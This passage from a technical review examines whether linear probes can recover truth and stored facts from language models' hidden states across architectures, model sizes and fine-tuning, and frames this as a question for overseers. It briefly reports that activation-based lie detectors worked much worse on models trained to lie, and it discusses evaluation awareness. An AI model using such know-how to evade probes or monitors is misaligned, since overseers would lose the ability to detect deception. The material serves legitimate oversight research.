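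## Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

To test the effect of architecture fairly, an experimenter would train two models of the same size on the same text with the same recipe, varying only which tokens can influence which hidden states, and then fit the same kind of probe to both. The six models that Burns and colleagues compared differed in nearly all of these respects. Several groups have trained better-matched models, but they scored them on ordinary language tasks instead of probing them for truth, so their results are only indirect evidence about latent knowledge.

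### The Ettin pairs

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) introduced Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair have the same layers and width and were trained on the same data, but differ in their attention and training objective. The encoder has bidirectional attention (over the whole text) and learned to fill in masked words, while the decoder has causal attention (over earlier text only) and learned to predict the next word. Most pairs trained on about 2 trillion tokens, but the largest trained on only a third as many because of limited computing power, so comparisons between sizes are less controlled than comparisons within a pair.

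The shared recipe seems not to have favored either architecture, since the encoders matched or beat ModernBERT, a strong recent encoder, and the 1B decoder beat Llama 3.2 1B on average.

Weller and colleagues also continued training each finished model on the opposite objective, with the opposite attention pattern, for 50 billion tokens, or a third of that for the 1B models. The table gives accuracy on the entailment dataset MNLI, a ranking score for finding the passage that answers a search query, and the average score on ten generative tasks.

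| Model | MNLI | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M encoder | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| 400M decoder | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 400M decoder retrained as encoder | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| 400M encoder retrained as decoder | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| 1B encoder | 91.8 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| 1B decoder | 89.9 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| 1B decoder retrained as encoder | 89.0 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| 1B encoder retrained as decoder | 90.5 | 40.8 | 52.2 |

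At all six sizes, the encoder did better on MNLI and retrieval, and the decoder did better on generation. Retraining one type of model as the other did not remove these differences, though retraining the 1B decoder as an encoder closed almost the whole gap on retrieval. On MNLI, the same retraining lowered the 1B decoder's score, leaving it 2.3 points below the 400M encoder. On generation, the 1B encoder retrained as a decoder scored slightly below the 400M decoder.

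Weller and colleagues fine-tuned each model on MNLI, which changes the weights and can create features that the pretrained hidden states lacked. The MNLI column therefore does not measure what the models know. The encoder's lead shows that it is a better starting point for this kind of classification. A probe on frozen hidden states might find a larger gap, a smaller one or none.

The generative tasks have the opposite problem, because a model can know an answer and fail to produce it. TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without supplying a text to consult, comes closest in the suite to testing stored facts. The 1B decoder scored 29.3 and the 1B encoder 7.6, although both had the same opportunity to learn the facts. But encoders are not built to write, so the researchers put three mask tokens after the question, had the model fill in the first, and repeated the process. They also changed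 the stopping rule for TriviaQA, because encoders are bad at predicting where a text should end. Much of the 21.7-point gap could come from this procedure.

The 1B decoder's score fell from 29.3 to 14.9 after retraining as an encoder. Either the retraining damaged its knowledge of the facts, or the facts are still there and filling in masks is a poor way to elicit them. In the terms used earlier, the information could be lost, moved or hidden, and we cannot tell which from the benchmark score.

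Results on multiple-choice questions suggest that the answer format matters. On ARC, a set of science questions, the 400M encoder scored 35.6 and the 400M decoder 33.6, though the decoder was ahead at 1B. On computer-science questions from the MMLU benchmark, the 1B encoder retrained as a decoder scored 37.0 and the original decoder 27.0. Weller and colleagues report that encoders also did better on SciQ, but the decoders' scores in two columns of their table appear to be swapped. Their separate table of decoder results gives the 400M decoder 91.8 on SciQ, compared with 65.6 for the encoder.

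### Attention pattern or objective?

Ettin cannot show whether attention or the objective causes these differences, because both change together. Training other combinations of the two could separate their effects. One option is causal attention with masked-word prediction. Another is prefix language modelling, a compromise in which attention is bidirectional over the first part of a text and the model predicts only the rest. The remaining combination, bidirectional attention with next-word prediction, does not work because a token's state can depend on the next word, which the model can then copy.

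In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained six models using three architectures: a causal decoder, a decoder with bidirectional attention over its prompt, and an encoder-decoder. They trained one version of each architecture on masked words and another on ordinary or prefix language modelling. All six processed 168 billion tokens. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, so they required similar amounts of computation.

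Right after pretraining, the causal decoder trained on next words did best. It averaged 44.2% on one collection of tasks, compared with 43.5% for the prefix-trained decoder, 39.9% for the prefix-trained encoder-decoder and 32.9% for guessing. Masked models cannot readily answer prompts, so the researchers left them out. After the researchers fine-tuned all six models on many tasks written as prompts, the order reversed. The encoder-decoder trained on masked words came first, while the causal decoder trained on masked words was among the two worst.

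Masked training worked well with bidirectional attention but badly with causal attention, so the effect of the objective depended on the attention pattern. When Wang, Roberts and colleagues switched a causal decoder to bidirectional attention only for fine-tuning, its scores did not meaningfully change, but they improved when the decoder first had a period of masked training with bidirectional attention.

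The design gave the models unequal amounts of feedback from the same amount of text. Ordinary language modelling computes a loss on every token, prefix modelling on about half of them, and this version of masked modelling on about 18%. The researchers also scored only the models' answers, so a model that did badly may still have had the right answer in its hidden states.

### Causal training followed by masked training

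A larger study, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025), examined what happens when one objective follows the other. The researchers trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters, all on the same sequence of English web text, and evaluated them in more than 15,000 fine-tuning runs, with six learning rates and five random seeds for each task.

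The control is tight in most respects, but causal attention always went with next-word prediction and bidirectional attention with masked words. The study therefore does not separate the two in pretraining any better than Ettin does. Its advantages are that every model had bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, and that the researchers varied how much of each kind of training a model received. These are the results for 610M models after 42,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens, with 40% of the words masked in masked training:

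| Task type | Masked only | Causal only | 10,000 causal steps, then 32,000 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 87.0 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.2 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 62.8 | 42.1 | 67.8 |
| Retrieval | 79.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 |

Masked training beat causal training on three of the four task types, but causal training followed by masked training did best on all four. The difference on retrieval was well within measurement uncertainty.

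The large gap in the third row comes mostly from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset on which the masked model scored 39.9 and the causal model 0.4. On SQuAD, a simpler reading-comprehension dataset, the scores were 77.8 and 69.4. The 0.4 looks more like failed fine-tuning than missing information. The causal models had at most 1,000 steps to learn the task and adjust to an attention pattern they had never used, a disadvantage unrelated to what they learned in pretraining.

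A second experiment supports this explanation. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave the finished causal and masked models another 22,000 steps of masked training. The causal model's ReCoRD score rose to 52.1, slightly above the 51.2 of the model trained only with masking. It also scored higher on classification, 88.4 to 87.5, but about one point lower across the three passage tasks. The causal model could therefore acquire what it had initially lacked with about half as much further training as it had already had.

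After 2,000 steps, the causal model scored 47.8 on retrieval and the masked model scored 30.6, probably because causal training provides feedback on every token. By step 40,000, the masked model was ahead, 79.3 to 76.1.

These results seem to contradict Ettin, where decoders retrained as encoders still trailed the original encoders on MNLI. Weller and colleagues suspect that a causal start helped only because the models were trained on just 100 billion tokens, too few for causal training to lose its early lead. But the experiments also differ in how long the masked training was relative to the original training. Both added roughly 50 billion tokens, which was half the length of the original training in the other study but about 2.5% of it in Ettin's fully trained pairs, so the Ettin decoders may not have had enough masked training to catch up. Ettin also used a variant of masked training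 that predicts each masked word from the previous token's state.

### Reading the input back from the hidden states

One can also compare architectures by measuring how much of the input text can be read from their hidden states. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, did this for two encoder models and five decoder models. For each model, they used encyclopedia text to train a linear decoder, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then tried to use it to reconstruct 200 texts from each of several other sources.

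On news articles, the encoders RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT had token F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.89 (both missed and invented tokens lower F1). The decoders scored between 0.71 and 0.82, with OPT highest. The researchers conclude that encoders preserve more information, but this depends on the measure. On BLEU-4, which measures matching sequences of up to four tokens, DistilBERT scored 0.36 on the same articles, lower than all five decoders.

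In RoBERTa-large, token recovery was highest at the first layer and declined gradually towards the last. In OPT-2.7B, it rose sharply over the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Wang, Ding and Zou describe the fall as "forgetting", in which the model discards details of the input as it prepares to predict the next word. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding that truth probes trained without labels often do worse on the last layer. But RoBERTa and OPT differ in size and training data as well as architecture, so the contrast could have other causes.

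Nor do the measurements show that information disappears. The researchers connect token recovery to mutual information through Fano's inequality. Let P be the share of tokens that the best possible decoder recovers and N the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If all tokens are equally common and N is large, the hidden states contain on average at least

P log(N − 1) − H_b(P)

bits about each token, where the logarithm is to base 2 and H_b(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. With 50,000 possible tokens and P = 0.8, this is 11.8 bits out of a maximum of 15.6. The formula gives only a minimum, however. When a linear decoder becomes less accurate, the guaranteed minimum falls, but the actual amount of information may not.

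Recovering input tokens also differs from recovering knowledge. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" might be perfectly recoverable from a hidden state that contains no sign that it is false. Conversely, a truth probe could work well at a layer where the exact wording has become hard to recover. Architectures may therefore rank differently by token recovery than by truth probes.

### Why the prompt is still there

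A mathematical result gives a stronger reason to doubt that decoders forget their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a decoder-only transformer's initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the model gives every prompt a different hidden state at its last token.

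The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final hidden state when the model has weights θ, and consider the squared distance between the two states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide if h(θ) = 0. The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, an especially smooth kind of function, so h is too. This means h is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts first differ at an early token, for example, they can set an attention head to copy information about that token to the end. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide.

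The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent is itself a real-analytic function of the weights, and it cannot map a region with positive volume into the zero-volume set where collisions occur. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six trained models and found no collisions. They then built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It works from left to right, running the model on the recovered prefix plus each candidate token until one reproduces the observed state at that position. This requires the model's weights and the state at every position. The paper leaves open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone.

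Finite precision and unusual components can break the guarantee. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number with 4 bits. The prompts that were hardest to tell apart also became less well separated as the context grew longer. The theorem doesn't cover OPT, because the proof requires a smooth activation function and OPT uses ReLU, which has a kink. The theorem therefore makes the "forgetting" account less likely in general but doesn't strictly refute it for OPT.

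In most decoders, then, information in the prompt that a probe can no longer find is still present but has become harder to extract. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the prompt's mutual information with the state is intact, but its V-information has fallen. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computing the prompt from the state, since injectivity guarantees that only one prompt matches. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can find and run the inverse in practice, which is a more useful standard for an overseer. If fine-tuning makes a probe fail on a secret stated in the prompt, the theorem is a reason to try a better probe, but it does not establish which probe would work or how many labels it would need.

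The theorem implies very little about facts stored in the weights. It holds even for a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing. Such a model gives different states to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" because the words differ. Someone could recover both sentences from their states and look up which is true in a reference book, but the knowledge would then come from the book. If fine-tuning erased the fact from a trained model, the two states would still differ. The proof also covers only causal decoders, so it can't be used to rank them against encoders.

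### Converting a decoder to masked diffusion

Developers have recently begun converting trained decoders into masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps, with attention in both directions. The conversion changes the training objective much as Ettin did, but it is applied to larger models and is meant to generate text.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two 7B decoders with the diffusion models that other groups had made from them: Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA. For each task, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the correct output and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections. They then measured how many of these the original and converted models shared, and the average layer at which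 the contributions occurred. In the table, an overlap of 1 would mean the two sets were identical.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen/Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person in a short story | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Giving a year later than a stated one | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
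| Filling a gap between two passages | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In the first two tasks, the earlier text is mostly enough to determine the answer. In the last two, the model has to satisfy constraints from the whole sequence, and the important computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier. The overlap figures are less consistent. For instance, Qwen and Dream shared more connections on gap-filling than on naming the person. Disabling the connections shared on the naming task cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%, so some of the shared connections clearly matter. Individual components in the converted models also tended to favor particular output tokens less strongly, which suggests the relevant information was spread over more of them.

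This reorganisation could easily break a frozen probe. If an overseer had trained a probe on a middle layer of Qwen and the relevant computation happens in Dream's early layers, the probe might fail even though Dream performs the task better (on the number task, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 47.7%). A refitted probe might succeed at another layer, which would mean the information had moved, but Kong and colleagues did not test this. They also analysed only examples that both models answered correctly, so the study cannot show what the conversion lost. They note that the conversion changed the objective, the training data and the way the model generates text all at once.

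### The missing probe

None of these studies reports a truth probe, or any probe for stored facts, on its matched models, so they lack the experiment that would settle whether architecture affects recoverability. The comparison by Sadiekh and colleagues comes closest, but its encoders and decoders were trained on different data.

The Ettin models would make the experiment fairly easy. An experimenter could run the same labelled statements through both models in a pair and fit a supervised probe to each. The choice of token would need care, since averaging over all tokens, for example, would put the decoder at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to choose the best token position and layer for each model on one set of statements and test the probes on another. Versions of both models with random weights would serve as a control.

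Fitting a probe on the 1B decoder, then applying it both frozen and refitted to the version retrained as an encoder, would help explain why the TriviaQA score fell from 29.3 to 14.9. Weller and colleagues released the training data and more than 200 checkpoints, so one could also check how often each fact occurred in training and when it became decodable. An encoder and decoder could still match on truth probes only because neither had learned the facts. This is a risk at the smaller sizes, since the 17M decoder scored just 2.6 on TriviaQA.

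## Model size and the number of labels

The Ettin models come in pairs of equal size, but most published comparisons involve models of different sizes, and the number of labelled examples varies widely between experiments. Model size and the number of labels both affect a probe's score, so one needs to know how large a gap they would produce on their own before attributing a gap to architecture or fine-tuning.

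### Two laws for probe error

The best estimate comes from Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and varied the number of labels from 32 to 1 million. The six tasks were to detect false statements, assistants agreeing with false claims (sycophancy), policy violations, harmful requests, and harmful requests hidden in jailbreak prompts or in data that an agent reads.

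Each dataset consists of minimal pairs. The truth set, for example, pairs "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". The false ending is true of someone else, so the ending alone does not reveal the label. By contrast, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 public datasets. On half of these, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B reached at least 0.90 with 32 labels, so differences between models would be hard to see.

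Wu and Wei tested two probe designs. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token at one layer, like most of the probes described so far. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed token score.

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth fell from 0.18 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the 72B one. A power law fits the seven Qwen2.5 sizes closely:

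E(N) = A N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 is the predicted error at 1B, and α = 0.22. Each doubling of model size multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86.

E(N) is a floor that the error approaches as labels accumulate. With no labels, a probe can only guess, so its error is 0.5. The second law describes the path from there to the floor:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

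D is the number of labels and B = 3,400. The last fraction is the share of the distance still to cover, which is 1 with no labels and one half when D√N = B. A model four times as large therefore needs half as many labels to cover the same share. This is surprising because the all-layer probe has more weights to fit on larger models, from 21,504 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 655,360 on the largest.

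Suppose someone compares a 7B model with a 72B model using 1,000 labels. The 7B model's floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) = 0.098, and the share still to cover is 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 2.65) = 0.56. Its predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56, or about 0.32. The same calculation with more labels and for the larger model gives:

| Labels | Error at 7B | Error at 72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.185 | 0.14 |
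| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

More labels would remove about 70% of the 0.14 gap, so most of the information that seemed to be missing from the smaller model was already in its hidden states, in a form that a linear probe could read. If the two models also had different architectures, the gap could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

### How closely real models follow the laws

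The size law is the more accurate of the two. Every Qwen2.5 model's error on truth is within 0.012 of the line. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only the three smallest models, it predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases. Assuming that these larger models had the same error as the 3B model was that accurate in 23% of cases.

The label law's predictions are off by a root-mean-square average of 0.030 and by 0.115 at worst. To reach an error of 0.20, the 7B model needed 6,200 labels, compared with the law's prediction of about 3,800, and the 72B model needed 480, compared with about 850. The actual gap between the two models at 1,000 labels was therefore wider than in the example. The square-root dependence on N is also approximate. When Wu and Wei let the exponent on N vary, the best-fitting value for truth ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across families.

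Two models are too few to estimate the effect of size. Estimates of α from pairs of Qwen2.5 models adjacent in size ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one pair the larger model had the higher error. The estimates became stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest.

The last-token probe follows the same size law with different constants. It covers half the distance to its floor with far fewer labels than the all-layer probe (99 rather than 2,132 on the 7B model, and 15 rather than 243 on the 72B model), but improves more slowly after that. The fitted curves imply that a last-token truth probe with 120 training examples, the number Vera had, would have covered just over half the distance on the 7B model and nearly four-fifths on the 72B model.

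The choice of layer can also exaggerate the effect of size. In every Qwen2.5 model, the best layer for truth was 64% to 80% of the way through. With 100,000 labels, reading the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model but by 0.018 on the 72B model. Burns and colleagues read the last layer of all six of their models, which may have put the smaller ones at a disadvantage.

The same concern applies to *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026), which used last-layer probes, usually fitted to 1,600 sentences, to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 generative models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The share of probes that succeeded ranged from 13.4% to 94.0%, and parameter count was the best predictor of that share. Size probably matters for grammar too, but some of the range may come from the choice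 of layer and the fixed number of labels.

The small models' results did not improve much with a more powerful probe. Wu and Wei replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network on the same layer of 13 models, and average AUROC changed by no more than 0.004.

### More knowledge or more readable knowledge?

A larger model may store more facts, or it may represent the facts it stores in a form that is easier to recover. The truth task doesn't separate these two effects, since a 0.5B model may never have learned, for example, where Bruce Darnell served.

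The sycophancy task separates them better. Wu and Wei built it only from pairs that the instruction-tuned 0.5B Qwen2.5 model had judged correctly. Error still fell by 25% with each doubling of model size, faster than on the truth task. The fitted error falls from about 0.15 at 0.5B to 0.02 at 72B. Some of the small model's correct judgements may have been lucky guesses, and the probe also had to detect the facts in a conversation instead of a bare statement. Still, it seems unlikely that the larger models did better only because they knew more.

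### Families of the same size

Model size leaves much of the variation between models unexplained. The table shows results for the all-layer probe on truth. The values in the two 8B columns were calculated from each family's fitted constants.

| Family | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Error floor at 8B | Labels to get halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
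| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |

By these fits, a Qwen2.5 model would need nearly 80 billion parameters to match an 8B Qwen3.5 model. Comparing models of equal size is therefore not enough to isolate an effect of architecture. The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are less certain because Wu and Wei had only two sizes of OLMo-3 and three of Ministral-3.

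The experiments do not show what causes the differences between families. Training is a plausible cause, since OLMo-3's error kept falling during pretraining while its size stayed the same. Qwen1.5, an older family, also had higher error than every other family at similar sizes.

Parameter count explains error better than depth does. In three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes, the larger model's error averaged about 30% lower across the six tasks, as the size law predicts.

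The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted in two ways, because each token passes through only some of the parameters. One such Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any token. Its last-token probe had an error of 0.044 on truth. The family's size law gives 0.028 for an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion, so neither count alone accurately predicts the error.

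### From plain statements to negated ones

Size may also affect whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and tested them on negated versions. A probe that only detected whether the city and country belong together would score false negated statements above true ones, because "Krasnodar is not in Russia" contains a matching pair but is false.

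A topic counted as a success if AUROC on the negated statements exceeded 0.5, which only requires doing better than chance. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-2-13B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and five with Llama-3.1-70B. They succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. Larger models did better within each generation, but Llama-3.1-8B matched the larger and older Llama-2-13B, so size was not the only factor.

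The layer may matter here as well. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and improved only in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues used activations from about layer 12 of Llama-2-7B, which they chose by how well true and false statements separated. But only one topic showed a clear peak in that model, so the model's score of zero might partly reflect the choice of layer.

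Width alone explains little here, at least up to 8 billion parameters. In the random-weights control mentioned earlier, which used Llama-3.1-8B and statements about animals, Bao and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 from four kinds of probe, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

### Where larger models do not do better

For some properties, recoverability jumps at a certain model size instead of rising steadily. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether probes could recover a name-task pairing from the prompt. The probes' final accuracy was at or barely above the baseline for the 160M and 410M Pythia models, but between 0.65 and 0.71 for every model from 1B up. The experiment had few training examples per class, so it could have missed a gradual improvement above 1B.

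The evidence is more contradictory for evaluation awareness, information in the hidden states that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power law with model size across 15 models. It excluded the Qwen models because of anomalous results, which it linked to possible contamination. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within two families and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.792 at 3B, fell to 0.690 at 7B and was 0.730 at 32B. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2B to 0.586 at 27B.

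The decline in Gemma is more likely due to poor transfer than to a shortage of labels. Manek took the direction from the token that answered a question, then applied it to the average over all tokens in prompts from a different dataset, whereas Wu and Wei trained and tested on data of the same kind. A property can become easier to decode in larger models even as a direction found in one setting transfers less well to another. Manek built each probe from only 203 pairs of prompts, but a shortage of labels should hurt small models most.

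*Did you lie?* tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. A size law fitted to base models is therefore weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive.

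The laws also do not cover encoders, since all of Wu and Wei's models generate text. The nearest parallel is in vision, where *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) found that linear probes of image encoders improved along a straight line on a log-log plot as the models and their training data grew. Text encoders may follow a similar law, but finding its constants would require new experiments.

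Without those constants, it is hard to correct for model size in Burns and colleagues' comparison of six models, which used at most 600 training examples per dataset. With 600 labels on the truth task, Wu and Wei's law predicts errors of about 0.47 for a 0.4B generative model and 0.35 for an 11B one, the smallest and largest sizes in the comparison. Size alone could therefore produce a substantial gap, but it is unknown how much of RoBERTa's deficit it explains.

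## Base models and their fine-tuned versions

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture, size and pretraining, so comparing them avoids most of the confounds in comparisons between model families. If a probe works on one and fails on the other, fine-tuning is probably responsible. The comparison also matters to overseers in practice, because a probe built for one version of a model may not work on the next.

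### Fine-tuned BERT

Early work on this question used BERT and tested knowledge of language rather than of facts. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on five tasks and then fitted new linear probes to each resulting model. One probe detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It was 83.2% accurate on the last layer of the original BERT, compared with about 50% for guessing. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy fine-tuning added or removed, by number of fine-tuning examples.

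| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | Change, full dataset | 7,000 examples | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,600 | −3.9 | – | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |

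After training on all of QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions, the probe for word order was barely better than guessing. Training on all of MRPC, where the very similar task is to spot paraphrases, did less damage. With 2,500 examples each, however, QQP did less damage than MRPC, which suggests that the difference between the tasks doesn't explain the full-dataset results.

The number of weight updates mattered more than the variety of examples. The QQP model's probe scored 73.3% after one pass over the data and 54.1% after five, the number of passes used for the results in the table. Training on only 7,000 QQP examples, repeated until the number of updates matched the single pass, gave a score within 0.1 points of the single-pass result.

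Most of the damage was in the upper layers. At layer 7, the probe of the full QQP model still scored 63.3%, down from 75.9%, so the model had not lost all information about word order. (Layer 2 hardly changed, but the probe was close to guessing there to begin with.)

Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether a second round of fine-tuning could undo the effects of the first. When they trained BERT on SST-2, then CoLA, then SST-2 again, the probe results returned to about what SST-2 alone produces. The same happened with the tasks reversed. But when they trained on MRPC after QQP, the results stayed near QQP's low level. QQP has a hundred times as many examples as MRPC, so training on it for the same number of passes over the data involves a hundred times as many updates.

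This is a direct but limited test of reversibility. The researchers tried to return BERT to its state after an earlier fine-tuning, not to its original state. Fine-tuning on CoLA brings the score back up, but it may do this by teaching word order again instead of uncovering what was there, since swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. Fine-tuning on MRPC may have failed to repair the effects of QQP only because it was too short.

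### Tracing a judgement through the layers

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied factual knowledge in two base decoders, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They compared each with its developer's instruct model, which had gone through all of post-training, and with a version that had gone through only SFT.

They first used causal tracing, which measures how much a single hidden state affects the answer. The prompt contains four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a final statement for the model to label. The experimenter runs the prompt with a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saves every hidden state. Next comes a false statement that differs only in its subject, "The city of Seattle is in France". The experimenter then runs the false statement again, but replaces the state at one layer and token with the saved one from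 the true statement, and records

M = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

A high value means that the replaced state carried information that made the statement look true. Repeating this for every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs, shows where such information is.

The maps of the base and post-trained models looked nearly the same. In all of them, the states that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token. The correlation between Llama and its instruct version was at least 0.98 on all seven datasets, and the lowest correlation for the SFT version was 0.979. One dataset consisted of facts from the SFT training data, so the result also holds for facts covered in post-training.

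These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest to tenths before comparing. Even then, individual cells differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the pattern would also appear in any model that can do the task. Replacing the subject's state in the first layers is almost the same as changing "Seattle" to "Paris", and replacing the last token's state in the final layer replaces the answer. The informative part is how the information moves between these two places. Du and colleagues call these places "knowledge-storage locations", but the maps show where information is during processing, not which weights store it.

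The researchers also moved states between models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, while states from the post-trained model often failed to change the base model's answer. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. They report the transfer results as heat maps and give no overall success rate for either direction.

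### The truth direction before and after post-training

To find a truth direction, Du and colleagues used a simpler method than logistic regression. They subtracted the average hidden state of false statements from the average hidden state of true ones:

t = mean(h, true) − mean(h, false)

The probe is σ(h·t). For Llama, it uses the states at the last token in layer 12 of 32. The direction t was computed on five datasets, and the probe was tested on a sixth. The figures are percentages of statements classified correctly.

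| Test statements | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on instruct | Base probe on instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the instruct model, the frozen base probe scored between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above the instruct model's own probe. For the SFT version of Llama, the range was 0.4 below to 2.2 above, and for Mistral's instruct model it was 0.2 below to 4.7 above. On cities, the base probe did much better on the instruct model than on the base model it was trained on.

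Surface wording is unlikely to explain these scores, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers trained on the text alone scored close to chance on most of the standard true/false datasets. The two probes' similar scores show that their directions work about equally well. A better method might still recover more than the frozen probe or the instruct model's own probe, because a difference of two averages is a crude classifier.

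The base direction also worked for steering, which means adding t to the hidden states to push the model's answer towards TRUE, or subtracting it to push towards FALSE. For false statements, let P be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before the intervention and P̃ the same average after it. The intervention effect is

IE = (P̃ − P) / (1 − P)

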